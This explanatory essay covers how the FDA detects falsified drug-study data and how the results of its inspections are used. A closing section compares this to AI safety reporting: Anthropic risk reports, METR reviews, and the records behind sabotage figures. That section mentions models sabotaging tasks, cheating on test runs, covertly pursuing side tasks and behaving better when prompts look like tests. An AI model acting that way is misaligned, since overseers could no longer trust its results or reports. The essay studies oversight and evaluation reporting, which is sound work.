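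FDA used the building's door records to confirm part of the misconduct. Chemists had signed that they extracted drugs from blood samples at particular times, but their entry cards showed that they arrived later. FDA (2010) counted at least 1,900 such instances between April 2005 and June 2009. The inspectors also found undocumented "prep" runs in a separate computer folder.

A chemist who recorded a false time may have done the work properly an hour later and measured the concentration correctly. Cetero's former lawyer said that six dishonest employees were responsible and that there was no evidence any result was wrong. That could be true and still not help the sponsors. If chemists moved control readings between runs, nobody could use those readings to check whether an instrument had been working, or tell the good results from the bad ones. Cetero's independent auditor thought the misconduct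 serious enough to cast doubt on the laboratory's data in general, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research May Require Reevaluation*.

About 100 drugs on the American market, 81 of them generics, had relied at least partly on the Houston laboratory. FDA couldn't list them from its own files because most applications were on paper, so it had to ask the sponsors.

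### Two failures that average to a pass

More recently, FDA has found suspect laboratories by analysing their data. In a bioequivalence study, each volunteer's blood samples give one concentration curve for the generic ("test") and one for the brand-name product ("reference"). Statisticians compare the peak concentrations and the areas under the curves. For the generic to pass, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of test to reference must normally lie between 80 and 125 percent.

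In 2019 FDA inspected Panexcell Clinical Lab in Mumbai and asked it to split one study of 24 volunteers in half. FDA's letter to the firm gives the results for peak concentration:

| Volunteers | Test as a share of reference | 90 percent confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 71.3 percent | 64.8–78.4 | Fail |
| 13–24 | 141.8 percent | 124.3–161.8 | Fail |
| All 24 | 100.5 percent | 86.9–116.3 | Pass |

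The overall figure is the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of 0.713 × 1.418, or about 1.005. A reviewer who saw only the last row would see an excellent match between the two products.

Switching samples could produce this pattern. Suppose a generic really gives a peak 40 percent higher than the brand, a ratio of 1.40. Halfway through the study, someone at the laboratory sees that it will fail and begins swapping the test and reference samples. The second half then gives a ratio of 1/1.40, or 0.71, and the two halves combine to exactly 1.00.

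Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two halves of Panexcell's volunteers. Judging from the published intervals, their results differ by more than seven standard errors, which is a very large gap even if someone chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Panexcell replied that the drug was highly variable. FDA answered that variability should appear across all the volunteers, and that random assignment should have kept it from being concentrated in one half.

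### Different volunteers with the same curve

Inspectors found a similar split at Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad. A study there passed although the peak ratio was 1.36 among volunteers 1 to 41 and 0.74 among volunteers 42 to 72. Inspectors also found 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical curves, according to FDA's letter to Synchron.

People absorb and clear drugs at different rates, so their curves usually differ. To decide whether two people's curves were suspiciously close, FDA borrowed a rule that laboratories use to check their own work. When a laboratory measures a sample twice, the two readings generally count as consistent if they differ by no more than 20 percent. FDA applied this limit to readings from two different people.

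The invented concentrations below show how it works. Each difference is a percentage of the average of the two readings.

| Hours after dose | Volunteer 7 | Volunteer 49 | Difference, 7 and 49 | Volunteer 12 | Difference, 7 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 13 | 8% | 5 | 82% |
| 1 | 48 | 46 | 4% | 22 | 74% |
| 2 | 95 | 99 | 4% | 70 | 30% |
| 4 | 61 | 58 | 5% | 88 | 36% |
| 8 | 30 | 31 | 3% | 41 | 31% |
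| 12 | 11 | 10 | 10% | 19 | 53% |

Volunteers 7 and 12 look like two people, but volunteers 7 and 49 look like one person whose blood the laboratory analysed twice, with the small differences expected from repeated measurements.

One matching pair might still be a coincidence, because a study of 72 volunteers contains 72 × 71 / 2, or 2,556, possible pairs. If unrelated people match once in 5,000 comparisons, about half a match would be expected, and 16 would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance. But 16 would be unremarkable if the drug behaves so uniformly that people match once in 200 comparisons, because about 13 matches would then be expected.

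So it matters how often people match by chance, which the suspect study can't show. In a training talk, *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, Ren (2026) says FDA reviewers use studies of the same drug from other laboratories as controls. FDA made such comparisons for some of Synchron's drugs and found no similar pattern in the other laboratories' ratios. Ren also describes a laboratory where studies passed with relatively few volunteers, although larger studies at another site had failed.

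The arrangement of Synchron's pairs is also suspicious. Every pair matched one of volunteers 1–41 with one of volunteers 42–72, though only about half of all possible pairs would do so. If the matches were independent coincidences, and FDA had also looked for matches within each group, the chance of all 16 pairs being split between the groups would be about 1 in 70,000. Reusing the first group's blood for the second would easily explain the pattern.

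### From an anomaly to a finding of fraud

A pattern that chance can't explain may still have several possible causes. A technician may have mixed up two racks of vials, or a program may have copied a column of numbers into the wrong place. Reviewers who spot an anomaly therefore ask the sponsor to explain it, and may request an inspection.

At Synchron, inspectors found unusually direct evidence in a loose notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. The letters "B.F." followed the last pair. The firm said they probably meant a batch failure, and the only failed batch in the study was the one containing those two volunteers. Synchron later said that a freezer custodian had used the page to track samples needing repeat analysis. But 66 volunteers had samples that needed it and the page listed only 28, and the custodian had not taken out the relevant samples for 13 of those. The explanation also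 did not account for the numbers being in pairs.

FDA accepted that Synchron's study records were complete but objected that complete records could still be false. An inspector looking for missing runs, as at Able, might have found nothing wrong.

FDA mentions no such notebook in its letter to Panexcell. The agency relied on the split study, matching curves in a second study, similar anomalies in 11 more, and the firm's failure to explain them. It still told both firms that they had created false data. The notebook makes this hard to dispute at Synchron, while for Panexcell it is an inference, though a strong one given the number of studies. FDA can reject a study without identifying who was responsible, because the sponsor has to show that its data are reliable.

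FDA can find still more by comparing data from different sponsors, who would not normally see each other's data. Raptim Research, also near Mumbai, tested how skin products pass through pieces of donated human skin. It divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, and the results varied a good deal from piece to piece. Yet FDA found nearly identical curves from different donors in studies Raptim had done about a month apart for two sponsors.

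Raptim submitted an outside audit that had found no evidence that the laboratory had reused samples. FDA replied that it would not expect someone falsifying data to write down the steps. Raptim also removed the similar curves from one study and showed that the study still passed without them. Panexcell had tried the same thing, and FDA rejected it both times. Leaving out doubtful data made sense in the trial with the late ratings because the problem had a known limit. At these laboratories, nobody had explained how the false data arose, so there was no reason to trust the rest.

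### Repeating studies or withdrawing products

FDA decides how much of a laboratory's work to reject by asking how far the misconduct could have reached. Its answers have varied:

| Laboratory and year of FDA's notice | Main evidence | What FDA required of sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Cetero, 2012 | Door records, manipulated samples | Studies from April 2005 to February 2008: reanalyse the stored blood or repeat the study. March 2008 to August 2009: supply an independent data audit. Later studies: nothing further |
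| Semler, 2016 | Substituted and manipulated samples | Repeat the studies elsewhere |
| Panexcell and Synchron, 2021 | Anomalous data, and the notebook at Synchron | Repeat the studies elsewhere |
| Synapse, 2024 | Anomalies in data from several applications | Repeat the studies elsewhere if approval depended on them |
| Raptim, 2025 | Matching curves from different skin donors | Repeat the skin studies elsewhere if approval depended on them. Studies in volunteers: decide case by case |

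The dates for Cetero come from FDA's 2012 notice. FDA used September 2009 as the cut-off because that was when the company ordered staff to stop one kind of misconduct, though inspectors found that deficiencies continued into December 2010. For Raptim, FDA (2025) separated the skin studies, which it considered falsified, from the studies in volunteers, where it had found weak procedures. For the volunteer studies, a sponsor may be able to justify the existing data or reanalyse the samples.

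A sponsor usually has 30 days to say whether it will repeat the study or ask FDA to withdraw approval. If it does neither, FDA may begin withdrawal proceedings itself, according to FDA's letter to companies that used Synapse. A new study costs money and exposes more volunteers to the drug, so a company may prefer to give up a product with small or falling sales.

The drug can remain on sale while the sponsor decides and repeats the study. FDA changes a generic's rating to "BX", which means the evidence is insufficient to show that it is equivalent to the brand. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) explains that doctors can still prescribe the drug, but FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute it automatically. This hurts sales, because generics depend heavily on substitution. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly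 Falsified Data* reports that more than 100 applications, and potentially 200, lost their substitutable rating because of Synchron and Panexcell.

FDA argues that sudden withdrawals would alarm patients and that it has seen no sign of harm. In Cetero's case, Janet Woodcock, who then ran FDA's drug center, said an internal assessment had put the risk at "quite low". But reports of side effects are weak evidence of whether a generic is equivalent. If a generic delivers 25 percent too little of a blood-pressure drug, a doctor may raise the dose without suspecting the tablet.

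The repeat studies for Cetero's clients also took a long time. About three years after the misconduct came to light, FDA had received submissions for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21. It had withdrawn none, while its European counterpart had pulled seven Cetero-tested medicines. FDA refused to name the drugs under review, citing commercial confidentiality. Former FDA commissioner David Kessler said the agency might be right about the risk but should publish its reviews. Patients can now check for a BX rating, which is some improvement, but many drugs have that rating for other reasons.

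### Zolgensma and the delayed disclosure

Repeating the affected tests is less important if the case for a drug doesn't depend on them. Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that can kill children before the age of two. FDA approved it on May 24, 2019. On June 28 its maker AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, told FDA that someone had manipulated data from mouse tests in the application. That August, FDA said publicly that the company had known of the problem as early as March 14, ten weeks before the approval.

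FDA kept Zolgensma on the market. The manipulated mouse data were a small part of the product testing, which AveXis had used to develop its manufacturing process. The evidence that the drug helped children came from patient trials, and FDA said the mouse data did not change its favourable view of those trials. Withdrawing the drug would have denied an effective treatment to children whose nerve cells were dying.

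That reasoning supports the drug but doesn't excuse the delay. FDA could have examined the mouse data before approval if AveXis had told it in March. Instead, the company decided to finish its own investigation first. FDA said it might seek civil or criminal penalties, but Novartis reported in 2020 that the agency had closed the matter without further action. By then Novartis had promised to tell FDA within five business days of any credible allegation about the integrity of data in a pending application.

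## How much inspections catch and what happens to their findings

FDA inspects a small share of the sites where companies make and test drugs, and it seldom classifies its findings as serious. It is hard to tell from either fact how common fraud is.

### The 1 percent estimate

In the early 2000s FDA could not say what share of clinical trial sites it inspected, because it had no complete list of trials or of the hospitals and clinics running them. In HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), evaluators estimated the share in three steps:

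1. They drew a random sample of 150 trials from a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health. They discarded 43 that were duplicates, had ended early or listed no sites. The other 107 had a weighted average of 23 sites each.
2. They multiplied 23 by 15,268, the number of applications to begin testing a drug or device on people that FDA received in fiscal years 2000 to 2005. This gave about 350,000 sites.
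3. They divided FDA's 2,855 site inspections in those years by 350,000 and got just under 1 percent.

Because of sampling error, the true average could have been anywhere from 15 to 31 sites per trial, which would put the share of sites inspected between about 0.6 and 1.2 percent. The multiplication is a bigger source of doubt, because sponsors can run several trials under one application. If they did, there were more sites than the evaluators estimated, and FDA inspected a smaller share of them. But many trials never support an application to sell anything, and FDA concentrates on those that do, so it probably inspected more than 1 percent of the sites behind the drugs it approved.

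FDA replied that it preferred to choose sites by risk rather than commit to inspecting a fixed percentage. That is sensible, but FDA couldn't compare the risks of trials under way without knowing which ones they were, and it agreed that it needed a database of all of them. Three-quarters of its inspections were routine, and most of these covered finished trials. Inspectors verifying data usually arrived two or three years after the trial ended.

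The inspector general investigated again in 2010 and found that FDA inspected less than 1 percent of foreign trial sites, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* (2010).

### Fewer inspections and fewer inspectors

FDA's inspections of drug studies in people peaked at 976 in fiscal 2017, according to GAO's *Clinical Research* (2024). They fell to 891 in 2019 and 477 in 2021, then rose to 537 in 2022. FDA's figures for fiscal 2024 include 663 inspections of roughly the same kinds, about a quarter fewer than in 2019. The comparison is approximate because GAO counted inspections FDA conducted in a year, while FDA counted those it finished classifying.

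Factory inspections followed a similar course. The figures below come from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) and cover all drug factory inspections, including preapproval visits.

| Location | Factories subject to inspection, January 2024 | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 306 | 444 |
| India | 592 | 305 | 9 | 212 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 25 | 90 |
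| Other countries | 1,684 | 505 | 25 | 319 |
| Total | 4,743 | 1,671 | 365 | 1,065 |

FDA blamed the pandemic for the initial fall in inspections and a shortage of inspectors for the incomplete recovery. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug inspectors and lost the same number. The vacancy rate in that pool rose from 9 to 16 percent. Seven of the nine inspector posts in FDA's China office were empty.

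Inspectors complain about pay, workload and travel, which can take up 75 percent of their time. FDA can't replace them quickly, since a new food or drug inspector may need two to three years of training, according to GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026). In the bioresearch programme, more than 20 percent of inspectors were new after a hiring drive in 2023, and RAPS reports that vacancies left 6 percent of clinical research inspections undone between 2018 and July 2023.

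In March 2025 the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA staff, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*. Between September 2024 and January 2026 the agency lost more than 4,400 people, about 21 percent of its workforce, according to federal personnel data that MedTech Dive cites. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many inspectors left. Hogan Lovells found no drop in bioresearch inspections in the part of fiscal 2025 that it counted. In March 2026 FDA told GAO that it was filling vacancies and looking for ways to lighten inspectors' work, but GAO still lists as open its recommendation for a plan to retain inspectors.

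### How often FDA classifies findings as serious

FDA carried out about 5,600 bioresearch inspections between fiscal 2019 and the end of 2024. It classified about 1.7 percent as "official action indicated", the most serious category, and roughly 22 percent as "voluntary action indicated", according to Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio, in *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*. The shares for fiscal 2024 alone were similar overall but varied by type of site:

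| Who FDA inspected, fiscal 2024 | Inspections | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 609 | 110 (18%) | 15 (2.5%) |
| Sponsors and contract research organizations | 99 | 15 (15%) | 1 (1%) |
| Bioequivalence clinics and laboratories | 137 | 63 (46%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Animal and other nonclinical laboratories | 44 | 22 (50%) | 0 |
| All bioresearch inspections, including types not shown | 1,076 | 238 (22%) | 22 (2%) |

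Inspectors found something objectionable in nearly half of the bioequivalence inspections, but only one inspection was placed in the most serious category. The regulations may be part of the reason. GAO explains that they omit some basic requirements for these studies, such as keeping records and following the study's written plan, so FDA has fewer violations to cite. FDA has begun revising the regulations.

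Headquarters can also overrule an inspector. Between 2000 and 2005, inspectors recommended the most serious category to the drug center 195 times, and the center changed 133 of those recommendations (68 percent), mostly to voluntary action. In the files that the HHS Office of Inspector General read, the usual reasons were that the violations did not justify a warning letter or that the site had promised to correct them. The center also found violations in 26 percent of the inspections where the inspector had recommended no action. In 2024, several inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that the problems they found did not lead to more serious classifications. GAO interviewed only 15 of about 100 inspectors and did not treat their views as representative.

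Even an accurate classification would not measure fraud. Of the 42 warning letters that Weinman and colleagues reviewed, 25 cited a failure to follow the trial's plan and 13 cited research begun without the required application to FDA. A doctor can do either without inventing any data. Inspectors can also miss fraud. They would report fraud at 1 percent of the sites they visit if 1 percent were fraudulent and they recognized every case, or if 10 percent were fraudulent and they recognized one case in ten.

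The rate also depends on which sites FDA chooses. The share of drug factory inspections that ended in the most serious category rose from 13 percent in fiscal 2019 to 30 percent in fiscal 2021. During the pandemic, FDA cancelled most routine visits and kept many of those prompted by a specific concern, so the increase probably doesn't mean that factories had become twice as bad. The number of inspections in that category fell from about 217 to about 110 because FDA made far fewer visits overall.

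For the same reasons, a good rating is weak evidence that a factory's data are genuine. In fiscal 2024, 93 percent of drug factories had received one of the two milder classifications at their latest inspection. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* interprets this as a high level of compliance. That may be right about manufacturing conditions in general, but FDA's early inspections of Able Laboratories did not detect the falsification there.

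### The odds of finding a bad clinic

FDA typically visits two or three clinics per trial. Suppose a trial has 100 clinics, 3 of them have invented data, and inspectors pick 3 at random. The chance that the first clinic is honest is 97/100. If it is, the chance for the second is 96/99, and if both are, the chance for the third is 95/98. Multiplying these gives a 0.912 chance that all three are honest, so the inspectors have about a 9 percent chance of visiting at least one clinic with invented data.

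If *b* of *N* sites are bad and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, their chance of visiting at least one bad site is 1 − C(*N* − *b*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. If 3 of 100 sites are bad, 10 visits give a 27 percent chance. It takes 21 visits to pass 50 percent and 63 to pass 95 percent, which FDA could not afford for an ordinary trial.

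These figures assume that an inspector who visits a bad clinic always recognizes it as bad. If inspectors recognize only half of the bad clinics they visit, the chance of identifying one with three visits falls from about 9 percent to about 4.5 percent.

FDA uses a site-selection tool rather than choosing clinics at random. Suppose the tool marks 20 of the 100 clinics as high-risk, 2 of the 3 bad clinics are among them, and inspectors visit 3 of the 20. Their chance of reaching a bad clinic rises to about 28 percent. If the 20 include none of the bad clinics, the chance is zero, which is worse than choosing at random. That could happen if the people inventing data are careful. A doctor who makes up patients can give them perfect attendance and no complications, and Cetero's records looked unusually clean to the inspector who knew them best.

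Inspecting large clinics has another advantage, since false data from a large clinic are more likely to change a trial's result. FDA therefore probably has a better chance of catching fraud that changes a result than of catching fraud in general. This is less reassuring when a result is only just statistically significant, because false data from even a fairly small clinic can then change it.

### How the known frauds came to light

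In most of the best-known cases, something other than a routine visit first raised suspicion.

| Case | What first raised suspicion |
|---|---|
| Industrial Bio-Test, 1970s | An FDA official reading the laboratory's raw data |
| Generic-drug scandal, late 1980s | A competitor, Mylan, and its private investigator |
| Trial of the antibiotic Ketek, 2002 | A routine inspection of the clinic with the most patients |
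| Able Laboratories, 2005 | A tip from the quality-control laboratory |
| Ranbaxy, 2005 | A former employee |
| Cetero, 2009 | An instrument operator |
| Panexcell and Synchron, 2019 onwards | Odd patterns in study results, some of them found during inspections |
| Zolgensma, 2019 | The company's own late report |

Insiders exposed three of the eight cases. They know where to look, so an inspector with a good tip doesn't have to search 100 sites for 3 bad ones. But a list of famous cases probably makes routine inspections look less useful than they are, because reporters write about whistleblowers and secret projects, while a clinic that FDA catches inventing patient visits may appear only in a warning letter that few people read.

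The routes also depend on each other. Inspectors still had to visit Ranbaxy's factories and check Cetero's door records to confirm what the insiders reported. Without the right to inspect company records, FDA would have had little more than one person's word against the company's.

### Do inspections deter fraud?

Inspections may prevent more fraud than they catch. A doctor who knows that FDA might compare the charts with the submitted data has a reason not to invent patients, even if no inspector ever comes. The threat of a visit also makes fraud more work. Able's staff had to forge notebooks to match the numbers they changed, which took several people, any of whom might have revealed the fraud.

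The strength of the threat depends on the stakes. If a fraud is worth *G*, and discovery has probability *q* and brings a loss of *L*, someone who cares only about money will be deterred when *q* × *L* is greater than *G*. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, the loss has to be more than 100 times the gain. Prison and the end of a medical career could well be a loss that large for a doctor who earns a few hundred dollars for each invented patient. A company with a chance to sell the first generic copy of a best-selling drug has far more to gain.

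This argument is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of how much fraud inspections deter. Able and Ranbaxy show that some people were not deterred, but nobody can identify those who were. A researcher would have to compare sites that face different chances of inspection, and detect misconduct at them by some other means. The pandemic is hard to use as a natural experiment because when factory inspections fell by more than three-quarters in two years, FDA also lost its main means of seeing whether fraud had increased. Screening every submitted dataset for copied or improbable results would be a better measure because it doesn't depend on a visit, though it would miss frauds such as Vitarine's, where the measurements were real.

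FDA also does little to check that sites keep their promises to fix violations, which may make inspections less of a deterrent. Between 2000 and 2005, its device center made 36 follow-up inspections after 1,048 inspections that had found violations. Its drug center did not track follow-up inspections. FDA responded to 70 percent of the most serious cases with a warning letter, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that disqualifying the data was the main official action in only 2 of 348 cases.

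### Announced and unannounced visits

A company that knows the date of an inspection can tidy its laboratory, coach its staff and destroy loose notes. FDA generally does not warn American factories of routine inspections, but it has historically announced its visits to foreign ones. On those visits it also usually relied on the company to provide an interpreter, so the inspector might hear an analyst's answer only through someone the company had chosen.

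In March 2022 FDA began a pilot in India and China to compare inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead with those announced 72 hours ahead or less, sometimes under an hour. By May 2024 it had started 94 short-notice or unannounced inspections in India and 16 in China, out of a planned total of about 250. FDA is comparing what inspectors find and what the visits cost, and it expected the full evaluation to take several years, according to GAO. Early in the pilot, inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there, and one factory had gone out of business.

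In May 2025, before the final results were in, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories beyond the pilot. It argued that foreign companies should face the same scrutiny as American ones. The change applies to factories and does not by itself alter how FDA inspects foreign clinics.

Unannounced inspections in FDA's pilot require more inspectors, who are scarce. For safety, FDA sends two on each unannounced visit, whereas it used to send one on most foreign inspections. If that halves the number of factories FDA can visit, an unannounced inspection has to be twice as likely to uncover a serious problem for FDA to find as many. Unannounced inspections might be that much more effective, particularly at finding problems a company can hide in a week. Surprise helps less against fraud that the company has already written into its records.

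### Ketek and the uninformed advisers

Catching fraud is of limited use if FDA doesn't tell the people judging the drug. FDA worried that Ketek, an antibiotic for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis, might damage the liver, so the drug's maker, Aventis, ran a safety trial of about 24,000 patients treated by ordinary doctors. In 2002 FDA inspected the clinic that had enrolled the most patients, an Alabama practice with more than 400, and found evidence of fabrication. The doctor later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

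In January 2003, during the criminal investigation, FDA presented the trial to a committee of outside advisers without mentioning the fraud. The committee voted 11 to 1 to recommend approval. David Ross, a physician who had worked on FDA's review of Ketek, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that inspections of nine other clinics with many patients had also revealed serious violations.

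FDA's leaders told Congress that they could not disclose an open criminal investigation. They also said that FDA had approved Ketek in April 2004 without relying on the trial, using instead other trials and reports from countries where the drug was already sold. Secrecy could justify withholding the doctor's name, but it doesn't explain why FDA asked the advisers to judge a trial whose data it already had reason to doubt. FDA could have postponed the meeting, or said only that it had not finished checking the data. Reports from abroad were a poor substitute for a trial, since doctors report only some of the harm they see. In February 2007, after cases of liver failure and several deaths, FDA withdrew its approval of Ketek for sinusitis and bronchitis but kept it for pneumonia.

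In this case FDA's method of choosing clinics worked. The agency went to the largest one and found the fraud before the vote.

### Published trials that leave out FDA's findings

Doctors who read about a trial in a journal may not learn what FDA found either. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) examined how often published articles mentioned serious problems that inspectors had found at the trials' sites.

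Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, collected documents on 421 inspections, dated between 1998 and 2013, that FDA had placed in its most serious category. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but FDA had blacked out so much that Seife and a group of students could identify only 101. Seife describes in Slate (2015) how they worked out what some of the redactions hid by cross-checking trial registries and running carefully worded Google searches. Of the 101 trials, 68 had been published, and the documents tied a specific violation to 57 of those. Seife had to leave the other 11, including two Ketek trials, out of the main analysis.

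FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the 57 trials and for poor records in 35. The trials produced 78 journal articles, and only 3 mentioned the problems. Ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the omissions, because FDA had finished the inspection at least six months before publication for 59 of the articles. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged FDA's findings.

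Even the articles that mentioned a problem could be vague. One gave "protocol adherence and data quality issues" as the reason for excluding a clinic. According to FDA's documents, the researcher there had apparently broken the trial's blinding to control which patients got which treatment.

Some of the omissions were important. In one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, FDA gave its most serious rating to 8 of the 16 sites it inspected and decided that the whole study was unreliable. The published article doesn't mention this. In a large trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the reduction in deaths was no longer significant. FDA debated whether to let the company claim that the drug reduced deaths, but Seife found no mention of the debate in the journals.

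FDA typically excludes a site's data after giving an inspection its most serious classification, so the agency and a doctor reading the journal may be relying on different data from the same trial. But the study doesn't show that 75 of the 78 articles reached the wrong conclusion. It included a trial if inspectors had found serious problems at even one site, which might have supplied very few of the patients. The 57 trials also came only from the worst inspections, and only from those where FDA had left enough text visible to identify the trial, so the 4 percent figure can't be applied to medical research in general. Seife told HealthDay that the findings were no reason to doubt every drug in the medicine cabinet, but that the problem did affect the quality of the published literature.

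FDA has no systematic way of telling researchers what its inspectors find, and when the study appeared, authors had no formal duty to disclose those findings. Seife proposed that journals require disclosure, according to Relias Media's *Study*. Authors could comply without waiting for FDA to lift its redactions if the sponsor or clinic had told them about the inspection.

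## AI safety summaries and the records behind them

AI developers publish many of their safety results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, in which it considers its models and safeguards together and argues that certain risks are low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is about 100 pages long and covers all the company's models, including those that only its own staff use. It deals with four risks: sabotage by a model, very rapid automated research, the use of AI to make known chemical and biological weapons, and the use of AI to make new ones. Anthropic rated each risk low or very low.

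Developers choose much of what goes into these documents. Almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but they report far less consistently on tests of responsible behaviour, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Developers also correct these summaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report, opens with a list of changes, one of which lowers a test score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. A later correction was more serious. Anthropic had let contractors chat with its models with the bioweapon filters off, and had left the contractors' platforms out of its risk assessment. It has since changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An auditor who checked every test result in the February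 report could have missed the omission, because the mistake was in what Anthropic chose to assess.

### The records beneath one figure

Suppose a system card reports that a model sabotaged its task in 2 percent of 500 test runs. Several layers of records lie between that figure and what the model did.

| Record | What it contains | Why it matters to the 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact saved copy tested, and which safeguards were on | An earlier copy may behave differently from the one on sale |
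| Prompts and tool settings | The model's instructions, its tools, and its limits on time and computing | A model may behave better if the prompt looks like a test |
| Run list | Every run started, including failed, repeated and unreported ones | The developer may have started more than 500 |
| Transcripts | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning from each run | They are the nearest thing to a patient's chart |
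| Grader outputs | The verdict on each run, from a person or another AI model | A lenient grader may miss subtle sabotage |
| Exclusions | The runs left out of the calculation, with reasons | Some of them may contain sabotage |
| Analysis code | The program that turns verdicts into a percentage | It may count a missing verdict as good behaviour |

If the figure comes from a survey of staff, the corresponding records are the questionnaire, each person's first answer and any later changes.

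The 2 percent is 10 runs out of 500. Suppose the developer started 560 runs and dropped 60 because of technical faults, and the model had committed sabotage in 15 of the dropped runs before the fault occurred. The rate across all the runs would be 25 out of 560, or about 4.5 percent. Every transcript behind the published figure could be genuine, and the figure would still lack what FDA calls contextual integrity. But if the faults occurred at random, dropping the 60 runs would make little difference on average. A reader of the system card can't tell whether the dropped runs skewed the figure.

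### What outside reviewers have seen

Much of what the public knows about outsiders' access to such records comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Donations fund METR, but it also accepts free access and usage credits from developers. In its published work from October 2025 to August 2026, METR had four kinds of access, often in combination.

| Access | Example | What the reviewer still depends on the developer for |
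|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Replies to METR's questions about Claude Opus 4.6 | The records behind the replies |
| Unredacted reports | The Opus 4.6 sabotage report with its withheld passages restored | Anything the company never put in the report |
| The reviewer's own tests, with visible reasoning | METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The results of the developer's own tests |
| The developer's original test records | Transcripts of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | Which records exist, and which the developer hands over |

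The first review in this series, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), relied mostly on documents and answers from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied the full report, an internal critique of it and some sample data from its earlier tests, and let METR interview key employees. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. It published the checklist but could not publish the replies. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

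The exchange improved the report. A draft of METR's review listed 23 issues. After Anthropic revised its text and answered questions, the final version listed 12, some of them new. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

By March 2026 METR was reviewing the equivalent report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had withheld five passages from the public, and METR read them all and thought that publishing them would have cost the company something without much improving the public's understanding. It learned more from the answers to its questions, which numbered more than two dozen. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), two of the things it learned this way were missing even from the unredacted report:

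- Anthropic had used an automatic scan to look for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff had done a basic check of the exercises the scan missed, and they looked no worse than the rest.
- Anthropic's test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task had problems with its method. The model was probably less capable at this than the published score suggested.

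The second answer made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR could not have learned either fact from the withheld passages, because even an unredacted report is a summary.

Written answers also have a weakness, because METR had to know what to ask and then mostly had to believe the reply. Its own tests don't depend on the developer's word in this way. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable. New tests give a reviewer information about the model, but they don't show whether the developer reported its earlier tests correctly.

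### The survey answer that was not a "no"

In the February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, because its automated tests could no longer establish this. In one set of research tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.

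The survey asked whether better supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic set the threshold at a probability above 50 percent. It summarized the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

The system card gives more detail. Five of the 16 had first answered differently, with three saying that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

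METR then learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, which appeared in neither document. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the response with the others.

| | Below 50 percent | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
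| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |

METR reported this in May 2026 and called the summary inaccurate. It proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue. Because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, METR also wrote a second review that left out the complaint. It published both and recommended the original to readers.

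One answer in 16 would not have changed the result much. The other objections in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) are stronger reasons to doubt the survey as evidence. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent, which is not reassuring, would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1 percent.

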